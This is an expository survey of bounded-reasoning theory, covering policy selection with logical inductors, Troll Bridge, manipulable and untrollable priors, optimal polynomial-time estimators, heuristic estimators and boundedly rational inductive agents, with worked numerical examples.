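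If growth is slow enough, a trader can correct the problem by betting that every policy whose estimate is within a small distance of the highest is overvalued. It profits if that distance is smaller than the usual error. It bets against all of these policies because its orders must vary continuously with prices, so it can't single out the winner when estimates nearly tie. The trader needs enough time on the selection day to do this for the whole set. Demski thinks some growth rate is quite likely slow enough, but he does not work one out.

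### An unspecified problem in place of n

The first line of the procedure refers to a problem x, although the agent faces problem n. This is how Demski handles sentences that are distant in length. On the selection day, sentences about problem n may be too long for traders to write, so their prices would give the agent no information. The market instead evaluates an unspecified problem x whose selection day is today, using sentences that name only the small number m. Demski thinks the agent loses little by this, because the chosen policy can still look up sentences about the real n when day n arrives.

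Demski assumes that the length of a numeral grows like the logarithm of the number, which isn't true of the unary numerals of Peano arithmetic. He also assumes that no exponential-time trader can exploit the market, while the 2016 paper considers only polynomial-time traders. Such a market, he writes, must have good beliefs on day m about sentences whose length is roughly a fixed multiple of the length of m. "Good" cannot mean correct here, because the self-referential sentence χ_m is about that short and its price is always badly wrong.

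How much the repair matters depends on the selection day. If s(n) is log₂ n, then n has about m binary digits, and even a polynomial-time trader can write it on day m. But over a million problems share selection day 20 if we round log₂ n down, and a guarantee for one e.c. sequence at a time would cover few of them. If s(n) is log₂ log₂ n, then n has about 2^m digits, and only an exponential-time trader can write it out. For still earlier selection days, no permitted trader can write it out, but the question about x stays short in every case.

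The market must still give some weight to each problem that x could be. If the axioms don't determine x, different logical inductors can weight these problems differently, just as they can disagree in the limit about other undecidable sentences. An agent whose market put most of its weight on problems with obviously even digits would refuse to pay. Demski thinks policy selection has an advantage over his averaging proposal because it needs no arbitrary sequence of problems, but the weights on x seem to bring back part of that choice.

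### Coins, predictors and the agent's own existence

For the behaviour of policy selection, Demski offers informal arguments about the limit as n grows, without full proofs.

In the coin bet, he claims that policy selection converges to paying as long as the coin is too hard for the selection-day market to compute. If the digits are unpredictable to that market, it prices "the digit is odd" at about 50 cents, and paying looks $4,950 better than refusing. By day n the agent may know that the digit is even, but the policy it chose does not use this knowledge.

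In another problem, a predictor with less computing time than the agent puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. A second, open box contains $100. On day n the agent can work out exactly what the predictor did, so taking both boxes always brings $100 more than taking only the closed one. An agent that reasons this way takes both boxes, and the predictor learns this and leaves the closed box empty.

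Let g(n) be the last day that the predictor can compute. If s(n) is much smaller than g(n), the predictor can repeat the agent's policy selection and respond to the result. Market prices on the selection day do not yet settle what is in the box, but they can reflect that the box tends to be full under a policy of taking only one. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent. The agent can then one-box just over 95 per cent of the time, collect the million every time, and gain almost $5 more on average from the open box. If the predictor's payment is instead proportional to that probability, always taking one box is best.

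The days have to be very far apart for this to work. Suppose the predictor stops on day log₂ n and the agent selects its policy on day log₂ log₂ n. If n is 2^1024, the predictor stops on day 1,024 and the agent selects its policy on day 10. LIA has at most ten active traders by then, so its estimates of the policies may be useless.

Sometimes no day is early enough to select a policy. Demski imagines a creator who builds an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If an early market's probabilities leave open whether the agent exists, a policy selected using them would plant. But if the deductive process contains axioms or sense data from which the agent can infer that it exists, the market may assign its existence a probability near 1 before the policy is selected, and planting then looks like a pure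 loss.

Demski is more tentative about games between two agents that both select policies. He thinks it plausible that they would hover around the rule of cooperating slightly more often than expected, but notes that this is not an equilibrium, since a player facing that rule does best by cooperating a little less. In 2019, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* went further, arguing that updateless decision theory provides no conceptual tools for coordination problems among several agents.

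### Troll Bridge

Policy selection seems to fail on the Troll Bridge problem. An agent can stay put for a payoff of 5 or cross a bridge for a payoff of 10. If the agent crosses while exploring, a troll destroys the bridge, making the payoff 0. The best plan is to cross whenever the agent is not exploring.

A poor early market could easily prevent this. If its initial prices imply that crossing is dangerous, the agent crosses only when it explores, and each of those crossings ends in disaster. But Demski sketches an argument that even an agent whose market has good initial prices eventually stops crossing.

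Let L_n be the sentence "if the agent crosses in problem n, its payoff is 0". Suppose the deductive process has proved L_n by the selection day. For large n, the market should then assign crossing an expected payoff of 0, so the agent should choose a policy that stays put. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll destroys the bridge and the payoff is 0. Therefore, if L_n is provable by the selection day, it is true.

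The agent's own theory can reproduce this reasoning. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if L is provable, then L is true" also proves L. The theory therefore proves L_n, the market's expected payoff from crossing approaches 0, and from then on the agent accepts 5 except when it explores.

An earlier selection day only postpones this result. According to Demski, if the selection day keeps growing with n, it eventually comes late enough for the market to find the proof. An agent could avoid the proof by using the same early day forever, but its policies would then depend on a single price table, and the logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about a single table.

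Demski says he has not checked the argument in detail. In a comment on the post, Christiano doubted that it works and warned that both Löb's theorem and the words "sufficiently large" need great care. He suggested considering what happens when a trader with 90 per cent of the initial wealth tries hard to cross. Demski replied that such a trader would lose its influence at once in a version of logical induction where the price of a sentence jumps to $1 as soon as a proof appears. He would be surprised if the result were much different where prices rise quickly after a proof instead of jumping, but he could see how the slower rise might block the argument, and he agreed that someone should check.

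A small calculation shows why the difference could matter. Suppose the market gives the agent a 1 per cent chance of crossing and prices the proven sentence L_n at 99.2 cents. The missing 0.8 cents is the probability that the agent crosses and receives 10. The chance of success conditional on crossing is then 80 per cent, so crossing looks worth 8 and staying only 5. Staying looks better only if the price of L_n is above 99.5 cents, and LIA may price a proven sentence well below that until suitable traders join.

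### When to select the policy

Policy selection works only if the selection day falls in the right interval. Too early, the market's prices are not yet accurate enough to compare the policies, and too late, they already reflect the coin's outcome, so paying looks like a loss. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on where this interval lies.

Choosing a policy earlier lets the agent honour bets on easier coins, but the agent then takes longer to start choosing well. Suppose the market's estimates of the policies become reliable on day 1,000. If s(n) is √n, the agent chooses well from day one million. If s(n) is log₂ n, it has to wait until day 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. For an easy coin, there may be no suitable day on which to choose the policy, because the market may learn the digit before its other beliefs make sense.

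The logical induction criterion does not help with this choice, because it allows worthless prices on any particular selection day. Demski asks whether one can say anything formal about the best selection day. He expects so, but would be surprised to find a principled way of avoiding both errors.

Stuart Armstrong asked under the post whether an agent could look for such bets at the beginning and decide then what to do about each. Demski answered that the initial market's beliefs would not be good enough to recognize them. Armstrong also suggested that the agent could commit to ignoring the coin. Demski accepted this for the single case, but doubted that all information divides neatly into what to use and what to ignore. The agent has to choose among many ways a policy can respond to a piece of information.

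### Several levels of delegation

Years later, Richard Ngo asked under the same post whether the agent could add another level. The agent would use the market of day s(s(n)) to decide how to use the market of day s(n), and would use that market to decide how to use the prices of day n. *Predictable Exploration* had already raised the idea of deciding how to decide, and had left open which stage was the earliest one could safely trust.

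Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about what an agent should be updateless about. An agent that ignores too much of what it learns could hand control to entities we don't think exist, but if it ignores too little, it could miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

Martín Soto replied to Ngo that he and his collaborators had tried schemes with more levels. The extra levels give more protection against using harmful knowledge, but they also give power to a still earlier market, which makes more foolish choices. They still leave open how fast s(n) should grow. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution, because an early market has learned too little and is therefore chaotic. Knowing exactly which facts to learn first would require having already thought everything through or having started with the right beliefs by luck.

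*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) extends this to conflicts between agents. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose winning is worth $10, a crash costs $100 and swerving is worth nothing. If the price of "the other driver will swerve" in a driver's early market is 95 cents, a commitment to drive straight looks worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or $4.50. By thinking longer, the driver might learn that the other has already committed, and then the only sensible response is to swerve. Both drivers therefore have a reason to commit before they think further, and if both do, they crash.

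Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a comment that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since it can learn a fact and respond however its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide which actions should depend on which facts. Agents with different early beliefs will decide this differently and may fail to coordinate. If the rule for deciding depends on everything the agent later learns, the agent loses the benefit of early commitment; otherwise, it still relies on its early beliefs.

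Another commenter would let the agent use everything it computes and make it updateless only about what it observes. This would give up the gains from logical coins, but the agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto's main worry is that other agents might not follow the same rule and could exploit an agent that does. He reports that his work with Demski, which used logical inductors, treated the choice of what to update on as a free parameter.

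An agent that could rewrite itself might not keep using such a method. Policy selection fixes a policy and offers no way to go on thinking about which policy is best. Demski thought one could probably prove some consistency result, because a policy that would otherwise replace itself with a similarly fast one could look up what the replacement would do and do that instead. But *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) suggests that full updatelessness may be impossible to combine with logical induction. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when agents that maximize expected utility preserve their own properties, covering several versions of updateless decision theory. *Coherent Care* defends updateless reasoning against theories that always act on the latest information, but allows some forms of updating.

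### Early beliefs that answer later questions

Demski's unspecified problem lets an early market choose one policy for many later situations. In *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, Diffractor instead tries to let a later agent find out what its early self would have believed about its particular situation. A list of prices is not enough, because on day n a logical inductor prices only about polynomially many sentences, but there are exponentially many questions of the form "what happens if I take this action in that situation?"

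Diffractor therefore wants early beliefs to be an algorithm that can answer any question, with thinking time proportional to the question's length. This seems to give sensible results for the coin bet. If Omega asks about the trillionth digit of π, the early self has time to read the number but not to compute the digit, so the agent pays. If Omega bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the early self sees the answer at once, so the agent keeps its money. The agent also keeps its money if Omega spends months spelling out a number as 1+1+1+…, because that leaves enough time to compute the digit.

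A standard logical inductor can't answer just one question in this way. Its traders may base an order for one sentence on the price of any other sentence they can name, so the inductor has to compute all its prices together. With infinitely many sentences, this would mean solving an infinite system of equations, and nobody could check whether a trader had stayed within its budget.

Diffractor's solution models the market as a hotel with infinitely many floors, where sentences with L symbols are on floor L. Traders carry their money up from the ground floor. On each floor they can see only prices from that floor or lower, on that day or earlier. They bet, leave some money behind if they like, and take the rest upstairs. Each floor has finitely many sentences, so the price of each sentence depends on finitely many others, and a program can compute it on request. When a proof shows that a trader's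 shares are worth something, the trader receives the money on the ground floor the next day.

This restriction prevents a trader from correcting the price of a short sentence by comparing it with the price of a much longer one. Arguments like the one for No Expected Net Update need such comparisons, because a sentence about a later expected value can be longer than the sentence about today's expected value.

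Money also limits how high in the hotel prices can be good. Suppose a trader wants to correct the prices of all sentences with up to Ack(m) symbols, where Ack(m) is a one-number version of the Ackermann function. It carries its money up to that floor, and the market can't confirm that the money is not lost until around day Ack(m). The trader is therefore active on days such as 2, Ack(2) and Ack(Ack(2)), and inactive on almost all others. Diffractor is confident that for any constant c, the market can eventually price sentences of up to c·n symbols well on day n, and recalls being able to extend this to any polynomial in n. Beyond that range, the market can price longer sentences well only on fewer days.

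Diffractor concludes that an agent has to plan for its early beliefs about extremely distant sentences to be "total garbage". The proposed safeguard limits the estimated *influence* of distant situations, meaning how much the early self expects its own prospects to depend on what the agent does there. If these estimates shrink fast enough with distance, the early selves expect the agent's choice in a very distant situation to hardly affect them. The agent can then ignore the early beliefs and consult a later version of itself.

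Ordinary market prices do not limit the total influence a trader can claim. If almost nobody trades in a sentence, a trader can push its price to an extreme with a fraction of a cent, and so can claim that countless distant situations matter while risking almost nothing. Diffractor suggests setting influence by auction. A trader would have to put down money for each such claim and would get any refund only the next day, so its finite wealth would limit its total influence. How to run such an auction inside a logical inductor remains unsolved.

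## Other theories of bounded reasoning and what they say about distant claims

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that logical induction gives no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do and no usable estimate of how much computation a given task needs. Other theories of bounded reasoning offer convergence rates or algorithms that need less computation, but usually for a narrower range of questions.

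### Priors over sentences

The most direct approach is to define one probability distribution over all sentences and update it as proofs are found. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) defines such a prior and shows that it can be approximated. A random process builds a list of sentences, starting from the axioms. At each step it draws a sentence, with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and adds it unless it contradicts the list so far. The prior probability of φ is the chance that the finished list makes φ true.

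No program can carry out this process exactly, because a contradiction may take arbitrarily long to find. An approximation rejects only the contradictions it has found so far. Its probabilities converge to the right values, but the rate of convergence is unknown. A variant described in the forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* draws random programs instead of random sentences.

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* assumes that a user supplies some sentences with probabilities attached, such as "the coin lands heads" at one half, and wants to know the probability of another sentence. The supplied probabilities seldom determine the answer, so Hutter and colleagues choose the distribution that fits them and is closest to a prior, as measured by relative entropy. They also want the prior to give positive probability to hypotheses that could be true, but they weaken this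 requirement to keep Gaifman's condition. The resulting prior allows true universal statements to be learned in the limit, but no program can approximate it.

Neither prior helps with a claim that is distant in proof. If arithmetic is among the axioms, the exact probability of "the Ack(5,5)-th digit of π is a 7" is 0 or 1, and a reasoner who can't compute the digit can't compute that probability either.

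### Moving a belief with well-chosen proofs

A more practical reasoner might use a computable prior and update it by Bayes' theorem whenever a proof appears. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that someone who chooses the order of the proofs can push this reasoner's beliefs up and down forever without showing it a false statement.

The simplest version of the argument is mostly due to Garrabrant. Suppose the prior obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem probability 0, and let x be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Then some theorem t has a probability of at most one half given x. Otherwise, checking whether a sentence's probability given x is above one half would separate every theorem from every refutable sentence, which no program can do.

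The manipulator now shows the reasoner a proof of "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. The update rules out the cases in which x is true and t is false, which make up at least half the probability of x. It leaves every case in which x is false, so the odds of x fall by at least half. The updated distribution meets the same conditions as the old one, so the manipulator can repeat the process with another theorem. Ten such proofs lower the probability of x from 50 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. To raise it again, the manipulator proves statements of the form "not x implies t".

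The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, by which one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. A mathematician who finds this consequence implausible may likewise come to doubt the axiom.

The method works on any sentence the reasoner has not yet settled, including those it will later prove. A reasoner could also mislead itself, without a hostile manipulator, by searching for proofs in an unlucky order. Demski had hoped to avoid the problem by updating on "t is provable" instead of on t, but proved a similar result for that case. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches an argument that a manipulator doesn't need proofs strong enough to halve the odds, and so may need little computing power. A logical inductor does not update a prior, and the Convergence theorem guarantees that its probabilities don't swing forever,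 whatever the order of the proofs.

### Eisenstat's prior

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a Bayesian prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists this manipulation. It uses a random process like the one above but rejects a sentence only if it contradicts earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The main change is in how the reasoner updates. It treats the list as the order in which sentences are revealed, so when the k-th proof arrives, it conditions on the proved sentence being number k on the list, not just on its being true.

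Let μ(x) be the weight of x in each draw. As long as the announcements haven't ruled x out, the next draw produces x with probability at least μ(x), so the probability of x can't fall below μ(x). By the same reasoning, it can't rise above 1 − μ(not x). A proof of "x implies t" still rules out lists that contain both x and "not t", but no series of such proofs can lower the probability of x below μ(x).

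The probabilities also converge, even for sentences that nature never settles. Take a large finite set of sentences around x. After enough announcements, nature has revealed every relation among them that it ever will. If the set is large enough, the process will almost certainly draw x or "not x" before it draws any undecided sentence outside the set, so later announcements hardly change the probability of x. The limit depends only on which sentences nature announces, not on their order.

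This protection is weak for most sentences. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 1 per cent or more. For a sentence of 1,000 bits, the floor may be around 2^(−1000), so a manipulator can still move the sentence's probability across almost the whole range. Updating the prior also doesn't take into account that someone is selecting the proofs. After fifty announcements that all count against x, the next one is still modelled as coming from the same random draw.

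Computing the probabilities to any chosen accuracy takes finite time, but using the rules for "and", "or" and "not" to check a list of sentences for contradictions can take exponential time. As with Demski's prior, nobody has given a rate of convergence.

### Average error over many questions

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts with a bet on whether the licence plate number 7614829 is prime. About 6 per cent of numbers of that size are prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the probability to a little over 20 per cent. That is a sensible estimate for someone doing mental arithmetic, although the number is not prime, since it equals 271 × 28,099.

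The estimate is sensible because it would do well on average over many such plates. Kosoy's theory therefore takes in a whole class of yes-or-no questions, together with a probability distribution over the questions of each size k. An estimator P receives k and a question x and has to return a number within a time polynomial in k. Let t(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The estimator is *optimal* if, for every rival Q that also runs in polynomial time,

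E[(P(k,x) − t(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k,x) − t(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k and ε(k) is an error term that shrinks in a specified way.

Optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. Under some further conditions, when they give an estimate of 30 per cent, the answer is yes about 30 per cent of the time. The estimates for two mutually exclusive classes of questions add up to an estimate for the two classes combined. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem are close to each other on average, whereas two logical inductors can assign different probabilities to an undecidable sentence forever. Kosoy avoids most such sentences from the start, doubting that a statement like "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, since nobody knows how long it would take to settle.

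The error term can specify how quickly the bound on excess error tightens as resources grow. In one version, a second parameter K measures the available resources, and the excess error over each rival is at most M/(K + 1). However, the constant M may differ between rivals, and the broadest existence theorems use a looser error term.

One of these theorems covers every problem of this kind, but the estimator needs an *advice string*, a piece of text supplied separately for each problem size. The advice is the best program of limited length, and it may be impossible to compute.

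Another theorem covers problems for which a fast program can generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. The estimator generates many examples, tries every short program on them and uses the one with the smallest squared error. With a limit of 20 bits per program, it tests about two million programs on 160,000 examples. This takes a lot of computation, but the running time is still polynomial if the limit grows like the logarithm of the problem size.

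### Estimates that change with each argument

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies the informal arguments that mathematicians use when they have no proof. A *heuristic estimator* takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns an estimate. It treats two quantities as independent until an argument shows how they are connected.

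Suppose we want the chance that a random number n near one million and its neighbour n + 2 are both prime. Each has about a 7.2 per cent chance of being prime, so treating them as independent gives about 0.52 per cent. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to about 1.05 per cent. Their divisibility by 3 is also linked, which lowers the estimate to about 0.79 per cent. Each argument improves the estimate, but none proves anything about a particular pair.

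The approach suits distant claims because an argument can be short even if a proof would be impossibly long. But Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any estimator can accept the arguments that mathematicians find convincing without also accepting spurious ones. Without an agreed estimator, nobody can state a rate or running time. Someone may also be able to manipulate an estimate by choosing which arguments to supply, just as they can manipulate a prior by choosing which proofs to update it on.

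Later work tries to specify the conditions a good estimator should satisfy. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's thesis, studies conditions for estimators on circuits built from logic gates, including that estimates add up correctly and respect proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This condition resembles No Expected Net Update, which is a theorem about an existing algorithm, but it is still a requirement for an algorithm that nobody has found.

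### Testing decisions instead of pricing sentences

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) judge an agent by its decisions. In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, chooses one and states an estimate of the reward it will get. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't take.

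The agent competes with *hypotheses*, programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for it. Let e_t be the agent's estimate in round t, r_t the reward it receives and h_t the reward a hypothesis promises. A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, meets two requirements.

- It does not overestimate. The average of e_t − r_t over the first T rounds may stay below 0 but must not stay above any positive number as T grows.
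- It covers every hypothesis in a chosen class. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of r_t − h_t over those tests, must fall without limit as seen from the rounds in which the agent rejects its promise.

An agent may therefore ignore an attractive promise only if similar promises from the same hypothesis have failed badly enough. This requirement deals with the earlier example of an agent that never takes $10 because a wealthy trader bets that doing so would pay 0. If a hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and promises its full value, that promise keeps exceeding the agent's estimate, so the agent has to test the hypothesis. It finds that the promise holds and can then reject the hypothesis only finitely often.

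Oesterheld and colleagues show how this works for digits of π. In round t the agent chooses between a sure payment x_t and a bet that pays $1 if the 2^t-th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises x_t. That choice always pays x_t, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x_t. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 49 cents. If the agent's tests can't pick out unusual digits, this hypothesis earns about 50 cents per test, so the estimate must eventually be at least 49 cents too. The same holds for any fixed promise below 50 cents.

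The agent's estimate therefore approaches at least the larger of x_t and 50 cents. Because the agent isn't allowed to overestimate, it must earn that much on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can earn that much only by choosing the digit in almost all rounds where x_t is below 50 cents and the sure payment in almost all rounds where x_t is above 50 cents.

The agent never needs a probability for "the 2^t-th binary digit is 1". It gives one number per round, an estimate of the reward for the option it takes. It doesn't have to assign probabilities to sentences too long to write, or keep its numbers coherent across millions of sentences. But it learns nothing it could reuse to answer a mathematical question outside its decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also give the coherence properties of logical inductors.

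### What a BRIA achieves and what it costs

The main theorems give lower bounds on average reward. If an easily identified option guarantees at least L_t in each round, and a fast program can compute L_t, then a BRIA's average reward eventually reaches at least the average of these guarantees. If an option's payoffs instead look random to the agent, the same result holds with the mean payoff in place of the guarantee.

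These results also hold when the payoffs depend on the agent's own program. Suppose option A pays 50 cents, while option B pays $1 if the agent's program chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. An agent that worked out both payoffs and took the larger would contradict itself. A BRIA learns to take A almost always, because B pays nothing whenever the agent tries it.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs playing a game against each other can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. This includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theorem doesn't determine which pattern a given pair will reach.

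The algorithm that produces a BRIA holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis starts with no wealth and gets a small allowance that adds up to infinity over time, so even a hypothesis that has failed often can eventually bid again. The total allowance given to all hypotheses in a round shrinks to 0 over time.

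The auction takes little computation compared with LIA. If every hypothesis runs in time at most proportional to g(t), the auction takes about g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Some extra time is unavoidable, because if the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise $1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

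The proof also shows that the average overestimate after T rounds is at most the total allowance paid out, divided by T. One allowance that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest pays 1/(n·i²) dollars to hypothesis number i in each round n after round i. The average overestimate after 1,000 rounds is then at most about 1.2 cents. But a hypothesis with no income besides its allowance accumulates money slowly, and the fifth on the list can't bid 50 cents until about round 1.5 million. Replacing n with √n shortens the wait to about 73 rounds but raises the bound on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds to about 10 cents.

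We can't tell from this rate when the agent will start to choose well, since an agent can avoid overestimating by expecting no reward. Oesterheld and colleagues write that we couldn't use any theory in practice to work out at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent learns to value remote digits of π correctly but may value them incorrectly at first.

### The Hyena problem

A BRIA tries to maximize the reward of the current round, but many plans yield a reward only after a long series of actions. By then it may be hard to tell which hypothesis deserves the credit. If hypotheses bid for one action at a time, one hypothesis can start a ten-step plan and another can ruin it by outbidding the first at the seventh step.

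To prevent this, the auction could sell a plan, meaning a series of actions, together with the right to its eventual reward for a single sum. The designer must then decide whether the owner of a plan has to sell it when someone offers more. If owners may refuse, a hypothesis that happens to become rich early can buy long plans cheaply and use the income to keep better hypotheses out.

If owners must sell, the auction faces what Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel calls the Hyena problem. Suppose the agent takes some action on day 1, a fair coin lands on day 2, and on day 3 the agent receives 15 for heads or 5 for tails. The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible hypothesis should bid up to 10 for it. But a "hyena" can wait for the coin and bid only if it lands heads, offering slightly more than 10 for a reward of 15. The original owner then gets about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, or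 7.5 on average, so it can afford to bid only 7.5 on day 1. If another action is certain to pay 8, the agent will choose that one, although the first is worth more on average.

The owner could protect itself by setting a different resale price for each result of the coin. In a longer plan, the owner would then have to follow every piece of news that might change the plan's value, even news that never affects what the agent should do. A separate prediction market could set those prices, but the agent would again depend on probabilities for claims that nobody can yet check. If that market were tied too closely to the agent's actions, the problem of bets that go untested because the agent never takes the action could return.

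### A ticket on an Ackermann digit

Suppose that on each day n an agent can take 5 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if the Ack(n,n)-th digit of π is a 7. If nobody can predict these digits, the ticket is worth about 10 cents and the agent should take it. But the tickets pay so late that the agent will see almost none of the results.

A computable Bayesian prior might start with the correct probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. Two well-chosen proofs would lower the odds to 1 to 36 or less, a probability of at most 2.7 per cent, and the agent would take the 5 cents.

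Eisenstat's prior can give each possible value of an unknown digit a probability of 10 per cent by symmetry. This happens if the weights depend only on length, the ten sentences "the digit is a 0" to "the digit is a 9" are equally long, and nature has announced only that exactly one of them is true. But the same reasoning gives 1/9 to "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", where Benford's law suggests 30.1 per cent. Results for smaller n don't correct this, because "and", "or" and "not" don't connect them to the new case. A heuristic estimator could give both the 10 per cent and the 30.1 per cent if it were given an argument about how the leading digits of powers of 3 are distributed.

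This series of tickets is difficult to handle in Kosoy's theory because there is only one question for each n. At every large n, an optimal estimator would have to do as well as both an estimator that always answers "no" and one that always answers "yes", just as the forecaster was compared with two gamblers on the delayed coins. Kosoy shows that, without advice, only a nearly perfect estimator can be optimal when the answer depends on n alone.

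The theory works better if each n comes with many questions, such as whether a random digit among the 2^n digits after position Ack(n,n) is a 7. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, always answering 10 per cent gives an average squared error of 0.09, while always answering "no" gives 0.10. But nobody can generate such questions together with their answers, so the estimator can't learn from examples and would have to rely on advice.

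For a BRIA, the definition of coverage doesn't depend on when the agent sees a reward. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 9 cents would earn about 10 cents per test in the long run, so the agent would still have to follow it on almost all days. But the auction works only if rewards arrive promptly. If winners paid their bids at once and waited for the digits, a hypothesis that recommends the ticket would have to bid more than 5 cents each day to beat one that recommends the sure payment, and its only income would be its allowance. With the allowance of 1/(n·i²), all hypotheses together receive less than $24 in the first million rounds, enough for fewer than 500 tickets. The agent would take the 5 cents on almost all the other days.

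A logical inductor doesn't need to have seen the tickets pay. If the digits are pseudorandom relative to its market, its price approaches 10 cents, so an agent that follows the price eventually takes the ticket every time. None of these theories gives a day by which the agent can rely on its estimate for a particular ticket.
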